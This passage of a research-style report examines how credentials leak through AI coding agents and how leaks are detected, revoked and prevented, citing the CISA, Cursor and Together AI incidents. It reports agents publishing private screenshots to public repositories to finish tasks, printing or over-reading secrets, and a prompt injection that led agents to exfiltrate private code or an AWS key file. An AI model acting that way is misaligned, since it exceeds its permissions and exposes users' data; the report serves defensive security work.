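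The comparison also depends on which commits count as AI-assisted. Claude Code normally adds a line to the commit message listing itself as a co-author, but users can turn this off, and the line may be missing if a developer commits the agent's code by hand. The 1.5% is therefore an average for all commits, including many that contain AI-written code, and the rate for code written without AI could be lower. The line is most likely to appear when the agent made the commit itself, perhaps with little human review, so the 3.2% may be too high for AI-written code in general, though it is a reasonable estimate for developers who let the agent commit.

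A fairer test would compare secrets per line in commits by the same developers on the same projects, with and without the agent. Until someone publishes such a test, GitGuardian's figures justify checking an agent's commits more carefully, but we can't reliably estimate from them how many leaks would disappear if developers stopped using agents. The models have also changed since 2025. Secrets per commit fell across GitHub that year even as agents spread, so either agents still had a small effect on the total or something else outweighed their effect.

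### Passwords in saved approvals

Two later studies looked for secrets in a file that Claude Code creates. The agent asks for permission before running a command that the developer hasn't allowed before, and the developer can choose to allow the command permanently. Lakera, which sells security for AI applications, explains that this choice writes the exact command to settings.local.json in the project's folder. If the command queries a database, it may include the database password, which is then stored in the file in plain text. A developer who later commits everything in the folder can publish the password without having opened the file.

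Apiiro, a company that sells security for AI agents, searched public GitHub for these credentials and published its results in early November 2026. It found 2,539 different secrets in 1,994 repositories, including database passwords, API keys and logins for remote machines (Smith, 2026, *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*).

IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) reports that Apiiro examined 104,185 public copies of settings.local.json and found 1,379 secrets in 1,122 of them. The rest of the 2,539 secrets came from repository histories, shared settings files and saved conversations with agents. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the local files, but this must be the number of files, because the 1,160 secrets InfoQ reports elsewhere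 add up to 2,539 only with IT Post's figure of 1,379.

About 1.1% of the public settings files contained a secret. The risk grows as developers approve more commands. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files smaller than 500 bytes. In *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (2026), a user describes cleaning up their settings as a routine task and finding 37 credentials that had built up this way. Those credentials were on the user's own computer, where most such files presumably stay.

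A more capable model would not necessarily fix the problem, because the program around the model saves the command. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Cornelißen reports that only Claude Code, of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, saved full commands this way by default. According to IT Post, Anthropic's head of Claude Code responded on the forum Hacker News that the company was considering a feature to remove secrets.

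Apiiro did not try any of the credentials, so the number that still worked is unknown. Its count also doesn't show who published each file. ironPeak describes a security professional who approved commands without much thought and later noticed that he had committed the settings file himself, including database passwords and API keys. In other cases Claude Code made the commit, according to Le Fil IA's *Claude Code expose des secrets via sa fonction « Ne plus demander »* (2026), an AI-written summary of InfoQ's article. Some of the secrets were in the shared settings file, which teams commit deliberately so that everyone has the same rules. Anthropic's *Settings reference* lists the shared and local files separately, but a password in a saved command is equally readable in both.

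Such files also leak outside GitHub. A developer who publishes a JavaScript package on npm may upload the settings file with the code unless something excludes it. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera searched about 46,500 npm packages and found the file in 428. Thirty-three of the files, in 30 packages, contained credentials that TechTalks describes as live.

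That is one file in 13, about seven times the rate Apiiro found on GitHub. The gap is too large to be chance. One possible reason is that package authors approve more commands that contain credentials, such as the tokens they need to publish. Apiiro may also have used a stricter definition of a secret, or its sample may have included more nearly empty files. Leaks were rare among all the packages Lakera searched, at about one in 1,500.

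Ordinary scanners miss some of these secrets. According to Le Fil IA, Gitleaks and TruffleHog failed to detect all of Apiiro's finds, largely because the secrets were in the middle of shell commands and had no recognisable format. Thieves use the same scanners, so a password in a saved command may stay unused for longer than an AWS key in source code, although this offers less protection against an attacker with an AI agent.

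### The Together AI incident

Together AI is an inference provider whose coding agent published an access token. On 21 November 2026, the company notified customers in *Security event* (2026) of an incident involving some of the prompts they had sent in June and July.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that Together AI had collected samples of customers' requests to three models, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, while testing its software. Most dated from four days between 24 June and 14 July. The company said the collection was authorised, and it kept the samples in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data.

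The agent was working on xorl, a public Together AI repository on GitHub, when it committed a credential that gave access to the private repository. The company's automated scanning caught the mistake, and someone reverted the commit. By then an outsider had copied the credential and used it to download the samples. The outsider searched the samples for credentials to other services and tested the ones they found.

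Five of those were decoys that Dragos had planted in its prompts. Together AI is still reviewing whether the samples also contained real credentials. If they did, the agent's mistake, a single credential in a public commit, also exposed the keys of customers who had never used the xorl repository and had no way to notice the leak.

Faisal doesn't give the date of the commit or say how long the credential was public, only that it was long enough for the theft. The outsider apparently downloaded requests from 14 July, so the theft happened on or after that date, but it could have been that week or months later. Strangers often try AWS keys planted on GitHub within ten minutes, so 15 minutes of exposure might have been enough. Faisal also doesn't say when Together AI revoked the credential. Reverting the commit would not have revoked it.

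The case therefore can't be used to measure speed, but it shows that automatic detection can work and still come too late. It is also one of the clearest examples of an agent causing a leak, because the company itself attributes the commit to the agent. But people made the leak more serious by giving the agent access to a credential for customers' data and by keeping the samples after the tests.

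Together AI now checks all pull requests (proposed changes to the code) for credentials and is moving to credentials that have narrower permissions or expire sooner. It hired outside investigators and is working with the police. The company said it had no reason to believe that the outsider had passed the data on, and that it understood the samples had been deleted. Its understanding that they were deleted suggests that someone has been in contact with the outsider, though Faisal does not say so. The outsider may have been a thief or an overconfident researcher.

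### Agents that made private screenshots public

An agent can also publish sensitive material deliberately to finish its task. Glow's *PixelLeak* (2026) describes more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations that had ended up in public GitHub repositories. Glow sells security software for employees' computers.

In the cases Glow investigated, a developer had asked an agent to change how a program looked and to attach screenshots for the reviewers. People can add images to a pull request through GitHub's website, but agents mostly work with text commands, which had no way to do this. Many agents instead put the images in a public repository and linked to them.

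Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model, using a private copy of the game Minesweeper. The agent had to show the reviewers the images without adding them to the game's repository. It noted in its written reasoning that GitHub couldn't display images from a private repository in the review, then created a public repository. The instructions left the agent with few options, but it could have reported the problem to the developer instead.

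At one software company, more than a dozen agents adopted the workaround within about a week, because they had saved it as a reusable instruction for every task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. A mistake by one human developer would probably not have become standard practice that quickly.

Glow counted leaked images, though, and does not give the share that contained a readable key. Some of the most serious examples involve billing records and a console for moving money. The study is good evidence that agents publish private material without asking, but its numbers can't be added to counts of leaked credentials.

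A normal scanner won't find a key shown in a screenshot, because scanners read text and not pictures. The owner is also likely to look in the wrong place, because in 93% of the cases the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the company's GitHub account. One manufacturer's billing images were still online when Glow contacted it.

### Keys in chats and logs

Prompts and session records can contain many keys from a company's private code. According to daily.dev, GitGuardian found that internal repositories are six times more likely than public ones to have secrets in their code.

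In *Security Issue* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reports that its agent exposed a new production secret in March 2026. The user was removing old credentials from a file that Cursor sends to AI providers and asked the agent to help set up safer storage. The agent generated the secret with a standard command and printed it in the chat, which put it on the provider's servers and in the user's chat history before it had been used. The agent could have sent the command's output straight to the secure storage without displaying it.

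*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a similar problem on a larger scale. During a routine code review, an AI coding assistant could not find a configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables instead. Over ten sessions it repeatedly read whole configuration files, exposing live production passwords and access tokens for a personnel system. The agent needed at most a few of those settings. Udinmwen attributes the repetition to agents' lack of lasting memory, so a warning in one session may have no effect on the next.

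The article is tagged "NordLayer", a company that sells network security, so the case may come from a firm with a product to promote. The account also relies partly on the agent's own admission. It isn't safe to ignore such an admission, but an agent can describe its past actions wrongly, so an owner should check it against the session's log before deciding which keys to replace.

How dangerous a key in a chat is depends on who stores the session, for how long, and who else can get at it.

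### The Cursor breach

In autumn 2026, a thief used old session records to break into Cursor, the company behind the editor. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, describes how each stolen credential led to the next:

1. Cursor had issued an access key to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran AI models for it. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy data from a storage folder that the two companies shared. The folder contained traces of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor had permission to use for training models.
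2. A few of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had not removed. The attacker used these to enter some of the online tools that Cursor relied on.
3. Those tools gave the attacker access to archived source code, some customer-support emails and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team.
4. On 29 October, the attacker used another stolen credential to place tampered copies of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. They were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one.

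Cursor noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, deactivated the key it had given Fireworks and began replacing other credentials. It last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November and blocked that attempt.

Fireworks exposed the first credential in this case, and Cursor had chosen to store and share the traces. No coding agent published a key, but the training data contained passwords only because of the agents' sessions. Checking what agents commit would not have helped. Removing credentials before saving the traces would have kept the first credential from leading to others.

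Cursor reports that the traces exposed API credentials for less than 0.01% of its customers. That percentage is a poor guide to the damage, which depended on what the credentials gave access to. The attacker needed only a few working credentials to get from the traces into Cursor's tools, and from there to software that thousands of people might install.

Most of the traces came from 2025, so some of the credentials had probably been stored for most of a year or longer and still worked, like old keys on GitHub. Cursor gives no date for the first theft, so the attacker might have used the credentials within minutes of finding them or kept them for weeks.

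After the breach, Cursor emailed the administrators of affected teams a list of keys to replace and asked the services that had issued the keys to revoke them. Many of those teams probably had no sign before the email that anyone had kept a copy of their keys.

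## How fast leaks are detected and revoked

Customers affected by the Cursor breach had to wait for an email telling them which keys to replace. The first response can come much sooner when a key leaks on public GitHub. In one test, AWS restricted a leaked key 67 seconds after the push. But some owners take days or weeks to revoke a key after the first warning, and many never do.

Containment time has three parts, each of which consists of two steps:

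detection = sending an alert + someone reading it

decision = finding the owner + choosing what to do

revocation = revoking the credential + waiting for the change to take effect

The timed test, by the IT consultancy Xebia, covers only the first step. Xebia pushed a working AWS key with very few permissions to GitHub at 12:33:12. AWS quarantined it at 12:34:19, and 13 seconds later someone was using the key to look around the account. AWS's warning email arrived at 12:35:08, less than two minutes after the leak but 36 seconds after the first use, so even an owner watching the inbox could not have used the warning to revoke the key before that first use.

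### How GitHub passes a leaked key to its issuer

GitHub can't revoke an AWS key, but it can tell AWS that the key is public. A company that issues keys can join GitHub's partner programme by supplying a text pattern for each kind of key and a web address for reports. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program*, GitHub searches for these patterns in public repositories, public npm packages, comments, wikis and shared code snippets. For each match, it sends the issuer the key, its type and usually a link to where it appeared. The issuer can then check whether the key is real, revoke or restrict it, and warn the customer.

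GitHub recommends that partners treat every reported key as compromised, but lets them decide how to respond. The programme's contract, which took effect in March (GitHub, 2026), lists revocation as one permitted use of a report but doesn't require it. The contract does require a partner's server to confirm each message within 15 seconds, and GitHub can suspend reports to a partner that repeatedly fails to do so. Partners can choose whether to tell GitHub how long they took to act, so GitHub may not know how fast many of them are.

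Truffle Security thinks this helps explain why its scan of 224 million repositories found so many working keys from partner companies, including an AWS key in a file last changed in 2009. GitHub does not explain why it leaves the decision to partners. One plausible reason is that the issuer can see whether a key is live and how the customer uses it, and would be responsible to the customer for an outage.

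Issuers respond to reported leaks in different ways. Unkey, which manages API keys for software companies, automatically invalidates a reported root key and asks the owner to create a new one. It does not yet do this for the keys its customers issue to their own users. GitLab has a separate system for its top paid tier. According to GitLab's *Automatic response to leaked secrets*, the system immediately revokes GitLab personal access tokens but only notifies AWS about AWS keys. AWS then restricts the key and contacts the customer, who has to revoke it.

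GitHub's reports seem to help. Truffle Security found that owners were about four times as likely to revoke AWS keys leaked on GitHub as those leaked on GitLab or Bitbucket. Owners probably reacted to AWS's emails and calls, although the comparison does not account for other differences between the people who use these sites. Quarantine can't explain the difference, because a quarantined key still passes a validity check.

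### What AWS's quarantine stops

AWS controls what a user can do through policies, which are lists of permitted and forbidden actions. It quarantines a key by attaching another policy to the key's user. The current published version forbids about a hundred actions, even if the user's other policies permit them. A thief can then no longer start new servers, create users or keys, run AI models on Bedrock, or read files in Amazon's main storage service.

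AWS aims to prevent fraudulent charges without affecting the customer's existing resources. It has expanded the policy's list of restricted actions over time, including in October 2024, when Sysdig pointed out that the list was still limited. AWS last edited the policy in March 2026.

The user keeps every permission that is not on the list. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* summarises the cloud economist Corey Quinn's criticism that a thief may still be able to run commands on existing servers and turn off the audit log. Quinn's column, which ThreatCluster reposted, adds that the policy leaves Amazon's database service unprotected. This is Quinn's reading of the policy, not a demonstrated attack, but anyone can check it against the published list. What a thief could do depends on the permissions the user had before the quarantine.

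AWS can attach the policy to users, groups and roles, but not to the account itself, so it would not have helped with the 526 root keys that Truffle Security linked to companies.

The quarantine can also break legitimate software, even though AWS tries to avoid this. A program that uses the leaked key to read stored files, write log entries or call an AI model will start to fail. The policy also stops the user from deactivating or deleting its own key, so the owner has to revoke it from another account with the right permissions.

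The reported delay before a quarantine ranges from about one minute to nine hours, probably because AWS has to wait for GitHub's report. GitHub seems to scan new pushes almost immediately, as in Xebia's test. Codatus waited 4.5 to 9 hours after making existing repositories public. In that case GitHub has to search all the files and their history, and it may give such scans a lower priority. GitHub's contract with partners does not guarantee that it will detect keys promptly. If a key leaks on a site that does not send reports to AWS, AWS may never quarantine it.

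Even revoking the key may not end the thief's access at once, because a thief can use an AWS key to obtain temporary credentials that last up to 36 hours. *Exposed AWS Access Keys*, a set of study notes on Amazon's advice, explains that owners who don't want to wait can block every action by the affected user for that period. The notes also recommend disabling a key before deleting it, so that the owner can turn it back on if something important breaks.

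### The CISA leak

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, advises other organisations on how to respond to leaks. In May 2026 it had to respond to a leak of its own, and accounts from the people involved show how long several of the steps took.

On 13 November 2025, a contractor created a public repository called "Private-CISA" in a personal GitHub account. GitGuardian found that it contained 844 megabytes of data. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the data included passwords for dozens of internal systems and administrator keys for three accounts on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for government work. The contractor had turned off GitHub's protection against uploading secrets. GitGuardian's researchers first suspected a hoax because the file names, such as "Important AWS Tokens", were so blatant.

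The repository was public for six months, but some of the credentials in it were exposed for less time. Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the most serious leak seemed to have happened in late April, about three weeks before the repository came down.

By 13 May, GitGuardian's automatic system had sent nine emails about the leaked secrets. KrebsOnSecurity's *Lessons Learned from CISA’s Recent GitHub Leak* (2026) says that CISA ignored these alerts, but GitGuardian reports that they went to the author of the commits, so the agency may never have seen them. Guillaume Valadon of GitGuardian argues that unanswered emails turned a one-day incident into a six-month exposure. That would be true only if the first email went out soon after the first leak, and GitGuardian does not say when it sent that email.

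GitGuardian's researchers found the repository on 14 May and reported it that afternoon through an official portal for software vulnerabilities. By the next morning they had received only an automatic acknowledgement. They then contacted the journalist Brian Krebs and others who might know someone at CISA, and reached the agency directly almost 24 hours after their first report. The repository went offline that evening.

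The AWS keys kept working for about another 48 hours. In its review of the incident, CISA called its response swift but admitted that replacing the keys took longer than expected because of its complex systems and connections to partners. CISA also had no plan for a leak involving GitHub or cloud services and had to write one during the response.

Another key, described in Truffle Security's *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported It Leaked*, stayed live for longer. It was a private key for a GitHub App installed across one of CISA's GitHub organisations. Truffle Security signed in with it on 20 May, and GitHub rejected it the next day. Anyone with the key could read all the organisation's code, change repository settings and add machines to run its automated jobs.

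KrebsOnSecurity also reported that the App key was live, but its source was Ayrey, Truffle Security's chief executive, so the report is not independent confirmation. The claim is still credible because Krebs passed the finding to CISA on 20 May, the key stopped working within a day, and the agency's public reply did not dispute the finding. Truffle Security's title counts its "2 days" from Krebs's first article on 18 May. CISA had known about the repository since 15 May, so the key worked for at least five days after that.

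CISA needed more than ten different procedures, involving at least six vendors, to replace everything, by Truffle Security's count. Some credentials were hard to identify. Ordinary scanners would label the App key as a generic private key, and an investigator had to combine it with an ID from another file to find out what it gave access to. Other tokens from the repository still worked on 21 May. CISA eventually replaced every credential in the environments the contractor had administered, including credentials that had not leaked.

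After reviewing its logs, CISA concluded that nobody used the leaked credentials outside its environments and that no customer or mission data was exposed. The first claim is wrong if it means that no outsider used the credentials, because the consultant Philippe Caturegli tested the AWS keys and Truffle Security used the App key. It may mean only that nobody used them to enter other organisations' systems, in which case an intruder could still have used them inside CISA's own.

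### Why owners take so long

For *Pushed by Accident* (2023), Krause, Klemmer and colleagues surveyed 109 developers, 33 of whom had experienced a leak, and then interviewed 14 people who had been through one. GitHub had alerted seven of the 14, but three interviewees discovered their leak only weeks after the notification. Four others noticed a leak by chance.

Ten of the interviewees revoked or replaced the credential once they knew about the leak, and three did neither. Nine said their response had generally worked well, though five found the process cumbersome and four had to follow a procedure they had never used. The sample is small and limited to volunteers who remembered their leaks, so it can't show how common each problem is, but it does show that people don't always respond promptly to a prompt alert.

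The evidence gives times for most of the steps, although they come from different leaks and can't be added together:

| Step | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Sending an alert | Under 2 minutes for AWS's email (Xebia) |
| Someone reading it | Weeks for three interviewees (Krause and colleagues) |
| Finding the owner | Almost 24 hours to reach CISA directly (GitGuardian) |
| Choosing what to do | No separate measurement |
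| Revoking the credential | About 48 hours after takedown for CISA's AWS keys (KrebsOnSecurity); at least 5 days after CISA learned of the leak for its App key (Truffle Security) |
| The change taking effect | Up to 36 hours for temporary AWS credentials (*Exposed AWS Access Keys*) |

CISA's times for revocation also include the time it spent deciding what to do.

Larger samples confirm that warnings often don't get leaked keys revoked. Truffle Security reported the live secrets it found on GitLab and Bitbucket to their owners and issuers, yet about four in five still worked six months later. It found no attempt at a fix in 63.7% of cases. Many other owners tried fixes that left the key working, usually overwriting the file. In Leon's study of GitHub, more than half of the keys that owners had removed from public view still worked.

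According to Hive Security, Verizon's annual report on data breaches gives a newer figure, a median of 94 days from detection to fix a secret leaked on GitHub. Of the working keys that GitGuardian found in 2022, 64% were still valid more than three years later, so 94 days can't be the median lifetime of all leaked keys. Verizon may have counted only leaks that someone eventually fixed, or leaks at companies that actively track them.

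One explanation for the delay, given in GitGuardian's 2026 report, is that teams can't rotate secrets without risking an outage. GitGuardian's retests show that the keys remain valid, but not why, and the company sells a product for automated rotation. Still, the concern about outages is reasonable, because an old key may be in several programs written by people who have left, and the quickest way to find all those programs is to revoke the key and see what fails.

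Fear of an outage is a weaker explanation for keys to nearly idle accounts, which have little software to break. Where Truffle Security could list the other keys belonging to a leaked AWS key's user, it found a newer key in only 13.7% of cases, according to The Next Web, so most of these owners had probably not started a rotation. Many may not know about the leak. GitGuardian, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), gives this as one possible reason, along with a lack of staff, procedures or urgency.

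It may also be unclear who should act. The CISA contractor owned the repository, the agency owned the systems, and several vendors had issued the credentials. Even a phone call to the right person can go unanswered. In *What Happened When One of My AWS Keys Was Leaked*, a developer describes how a workshop participant accidentally published a key the developer had given them. AWS called within minutes, but the developer was in a conference talk, didn't recognise the number and didn't answer. The missed call did no harm because the key had very limited permissions.

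Fear of blame can delay the detection of leaks. One person in Krause and colleagues' survey reported that a project leader had dismissed the entire team because he believed one member was involved in a leak. The researchers warn that such punishments may discourage people from reporting leaks.

### Should issuers revoke leaked keys automatically?

Automatic revocation disables a leaked credential without anyone having to read an alert, find the owner or make a decision. Truffle Security demonstrated it by pushing a GitHub access token to a repository where a program scanned each new push and revoked any working token it found. The token stopped working after 12 seconds. In the planted-key experiments, the fastest first use came after about a minute, so revocation at this speed would have happened before it.

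This was a single demonstration by a company that sells scanners. The program works only if someone has installed it in the repository, so it would not have helped with a contractor's personal account. An issuer that acts on GitHub's reports can protect all its customers, including those who haven't thought about leaks.

The main cost is an outage. Quinn accepts that deactivating a key may break the customer's software until someone replaces the key, but argues that a thief can do far more damage. Whether he is right depends on the key. Automatic revocation is worthwhile when

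p × D > O

where p is the chance that someone abuses the key before the owner would have revoked it, D is the damage, and O is the extra cost of revoking the key before a replacement is ready. Suppose an outage would cost $5,000 and abuse would cost $100,000. The issuer should then revoke the key if the chance of abuse is above 5%.

In the Codatus test, outsiders went beyond a validity check with two of the 60 keys that were public for more than a minute, or about 3%, which is below the threshold in this invented example. But those keys gave access to bait accounts and were public for at most 12 hours, whereas many owners leave a valuable key live for weeks or years. The longer an owner would take to respond, the stronger the case for acting automatically. It is strongest for abandoned accounts, where there is nothing to break and nobody is likely to respond.

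Even a short outage might be unacceptable for some keys, such as one that controls a hospital's systems. Issuers could let customers mark such keys in advance and name someone to call at any hour. They could also disable keys instead of deleting them, so that an owner could quickly restore a key if disabling it caused harm.

GitGuardian, which sells automated rotation as a product, promotes it in a sponsored article in Help Net Security. Rotation can avoid an outage, but only if the owner knows every program that uses the key and can update them all. Most people who leak a key are not that well prepared, so automated rotation can't replace a response by the issuer.

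Key design and issuer records make false positives less of a problem. GitHub advises partners to design keys with a distinctive prefix and a 32-bit checksum, a short code calculated from the rest of the key. A random string with the right prefix has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing the checksum test. The issuer can also look the string up in its own records, and if it never issued that key, there is nothing to revoke.

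Real keys that the owner meant to publish are harder to deal with. Truffle Security points out that Google Maps keys are supposed to appear in web pages, but they start with the same characters as keys that let the holder run up charges on Google's Gemini models. Google would need to check what each key can do before revoking it, because revoking every key with that prefix as soon as it appeared in public would break working websites.

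An attacker might also try to cause an outage by sending the issuer a false report. GitHub signs its reports, and its contract requires partners to verify the signature, which should stop forgeries. But anyone who has a real key can post it on GitHub, which will then send a genuine report. Attackers would gain little by doing this with most keys, because they would lose access that they could have used for something worse. The exception is a key that a website needs to run but that a stranger could do little harm with. If issuers revoked such keys automatically, anyone could copy one from the site's public code, post it on GitHub and take the site down. Issuers should therefore exempt keys that are designed to be public from automatic revocation, and limit what those keys can do.

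## How well prevention works

Revocation begins only after a key is public, but owners can act earlier by blocking the upload, using credentials of little use to a thief, or keeping credentials away from the agent. Blocking has the best evidence so far. After GitHub began to reject recognisable keys by default, such keys reached public code about half as often. However, more than half of the live credentials in Truffle Security's scan of 224 million repositories are of types that GitHub doesn't block by default. Keeping credentials away from the agent could also prevent leaks through prompts and session records, but researchers have tested this only in small, artificial set-ups.

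### Blocking the upload

GitHub's push protection searches each push for credentials before accepting the code. If it finds one, it rejects the push and explains why, so the developer can remove the credential and try again. The check applies whether a person or a coding agent makes the push. According to GitHub's *Push protection*, it also covers files uploaded through the website, requests to GitHub's API, and changes that an AI model makes to a public repository through GitHub's MCP server. An MCP server is a program that provides tools to AI models through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools.

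GitHub blocks only credentials that it can recognise with few mistakes, because a false alarm interrupts a developer's work. GitHub (2022) reported checking for more than 100 types of credential, and Truffle Security now counts over 200, from more than 180 issuers. Less distinctive credentials get through, and GitHub looks for them after the commit, as Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection* explains.

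At first, developers had to turn push protection on. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) announced on 29 February that it would become the default for all pushes to public repositories. Truffle Security compared leaks before and after that date and found that recognised credentials were reaching public code at roughly half the earlier rate.

Even so, 199,843 of the credentials that still worked in July 2026 were in files last changed after the block became the default. Not all of them got past the block, because many are of types that GitHub doesn't block, and some probably leaked earlier, in files edited later.

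Across all years, 51.8% of the live credentials are of types that the default setting doesn't block. They include 51,067 connection strings for MongoDB, a database system, and 33,343 Google API keys. GitHub recognises Google API keys but doesn't block them, because Google Maps keys look the same. It does block Google Cloud service account keys, yet they are the largest group in the scan.

### How much of the fall push protection explains

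GitHub turned on the block for everyone within a week or two, so anything else that changed around that time could also have affected the result. In an experiment, it would have turned on the block for a random half of its users and compared them with the rest.

Faster revocation could be one such change. GitHub also reports many of the keys it recognises to their issuers, and Truffle Security counted only keys that still worked in July 2026. If issuers began revoking reported keys sooner, the count would fall even if developers leaked just as many.

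Other biases could make the block look less effective than it is. Owners have had less time to revoke recent keys, which makes the later period look worse. Some old leaks are also counted in that period because their files were edited then, and some developers had turned on the block before it became the default. The halving is plausible, but the true effect could be larger or smaller.

The total also fell much less than leaks of recognised types, which halved. Truffle Security found 11.09 live credentials per million files last changed in 2023, and 11.62 per million for the first seven months of 2025. But owners have had less time to revoke the 2025 keys, and after correcting for this using GitGuardian's retests, the rate fell by about 10%. If recognised types made up half of all leaks in 2023, halving them should have cut the total by 25%, so leaks of other types probably grew.

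New AI services may account for some of that growth. GitGuardian found that leaks of OpenRouter keys rose by 4,661% in 2025, and leaks of keys for Supabase, a database service popular for AI projects, rose by 992%. GitHub can block a new service's keys only after it has added their format. It turned on default blocking for 39 more patterns in March 2026 (Hisokawa, 2026, *GitHub Adds 28 Secret Detectors Including Snowflake and Vercel API Keys*). Truffle Security's copy of GitHub dates from August 2025, before that change. If Truffle Security used GitHub's 2026 list to sort the keys, the share that GitHub let through at the time was higher than 51.8%.

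### Bypasses and private repositories

A developer can bypass the block by saying that the secret is used in tests, is a false positive, or will be fixed later. If the repository itself has push protection, each bypass creates an alert, but GitHub closes it automatically unless the developer chose "I'll fix it later". A hurried developer who gives the wrong reason can therefore publish a live key without leaving an open alert.

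The default setting records even less, because it belongs to the user's account and not to the repository. GitHub's *What is push protection?* confirms that a bypass under this setting creates no alert. GitHub shows organisations how often and why their own members bypass the block, but it doesn't seem to publish a figure for the whole site. It is therefore unclear how many of the recognised keys in public code are there because someone overrode the block.

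An agent might also try to bypass the block to finish its task. Organisations can require a designated reviewer to approve each bypass, so that the agent can't make that decision alone.

The default also leaves out private repositories. A developer can push a key to one without a warning and make the repository public a year later, as Codatus did with its planted keys. The block applies only to pushes, so it does not prevent this exposure.

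### Checks before the commit

A developer can set up a pre-commit hook, a program that Git runs automatically before recording a commit, to scan for secrets. If the scan finds one, Git cancels the commit, so the secret never enters the project's history, even on the developer's own machine. A hook also works for projects on GitLab, Bitbucket or a company's own server.

The weakness of a pre-commit hook is that every developer has to install it, and anyone can skip it with a single option in the commit command. False alarms give developers a reason to skip it. *Argus* (2025) reports a test on popular GitHub repositories in which TruffleHog produced 370 false positives and Gitleaks 635, although real leaks were rare. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) cites an older warning that people may stop using a tool that produces too many false positives,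 so that it catches nothing.

A pre-commit hook may work better for agents than for people, provided that the agent can't turn it off, because an agent doesn't get tired of false alarms. But the hook checks only what the agent is about to commit, so it doesn't stop a key from leaving the machine when the agent prints it in a chat.

*GitHub AI Detects Passwords Hidden in Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that GitHub now uses AI to find passwords, which could help with secrets that have no fixed format. But a system that judges from context will probably make more mistakes than one that matches a format, so it may be better suited to sending alerts than to blocking pushes.

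### Short-lived credentials

Some keys may always get past the checks, but owners can make them less useful to attackers by giving them short lifetimes. A short-lived key expires by itself, so nobody has to detect the leak, find the owner or decide what to do.

Suppose an agent gets a token that lasts 15 minutes and publishes it by mistake. In the Codatus test, the earliest first use came after six minutes and most first visits came at around eight. How long the token remains useful to a stranger depends on its age at publication:

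time left for the stranger = 15 minutes − age at publication − time to first use

| Age at publication | Time left if first use comes after 6 minutes | Time left if first use comes after 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 9 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | None | None |

If a 15-minute token is equally likely to leak at any point in its life, there is a 60% chance (9 ÷ 15) that it still works six minutes after the leak and a 47% chance that it still works after eight. An agent that requests a token and publishes it straight away is close to the worst case, because the token has nearly all of its life left.

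Expiry alone does not protect a token that leaks on GitHub, because seven to nine minutes is enough for serious abuse. The mining operation that Unit 42 observed sent all its requests within seven minutes. If the token's permissions allow it, a thief can also create a new user or key that keeps working after the token expires.

Using tokens that expire after 15 minutes removes the problem of old keys, because an AI agent searching old code would find only expired tokens. Even a newly leaked token would work for at most 15 minutes, far less than the days or weeks many owners take to revoke a key.

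An owner can prevent misuse during the remaining window by tying the token to one machine. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes DPoP, an existing standard that requires a program to prove with each request that it holds a particular private key, so a stranger who copies only the token can't use it. Ganesan proposes keeping the key in secure hardware, where neither the AI model nor other software on the computer can copy it, but has not yet built a full version of the system.

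### Access without a stored key

If a program uses a permanent key to obtain short-lived tokens, a thief who finds the key can keep requesting new ones. GitHub Apps get their tokens this way, and the 474 working private keys that Mascellino reported could all produce new tokens.

With workload identity, nobody has to store a permanent key in a settings file, where an agent could commit it. When a program runs on a cloud server or an automated build system, the platform can already identify it. The program requests a signed statement of its identity from the platform and sends this to the service it needs to use. The service checks the signature, looks up the program's permissions, and returns a temporary credential. Some package libraries offer a similar arrangement, called trusted publishing, for uploading new versions.

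This suits an agent on a company's servers better than one on a developer's laptop, where Ganesan says workload identity fits poorly. Many tools don't support anything similar. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, the standard system for issuing limited tokens.

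### Limiting what a live key can do

Owners who have to keep a permanent key can still limit the damage, most generally by narrowing its permissions. In a 2025 incident that Ganesan describes, someone hid instructions in a public GitHub issue, and an agent that read the issue copied material from private repositories into a public pull request. The agent's token covered every repository its user could access. With a token for the public repository alone, the agent would have had nothing private to copy.

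Providers such as AWS also let owners restrict a key to certain network addresses. A stranger who finds the key on GitHub then gets an error, no matter how quickly they try it. This works well for a server with a fixed address but is awkward for developers who travel. It doesn't stop an attacker who takes over a machine inside the permitted network or tricks the agent into making the request.

Spending limits protect against large bills but not against data theft. A budget alert is weaker because it only notifies the owner, and spending can continue until the owner responds.

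### Keeping the key away from the agent

All these measures leave a usable credential within the agent's reach, and an agent can give it away in a single step. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal test from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. The prompt included ordinary set-up instructions along with a request to send the contents of an AWS key file to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic points out that a human contractor might have done the same, because the request appeared to come from the user.

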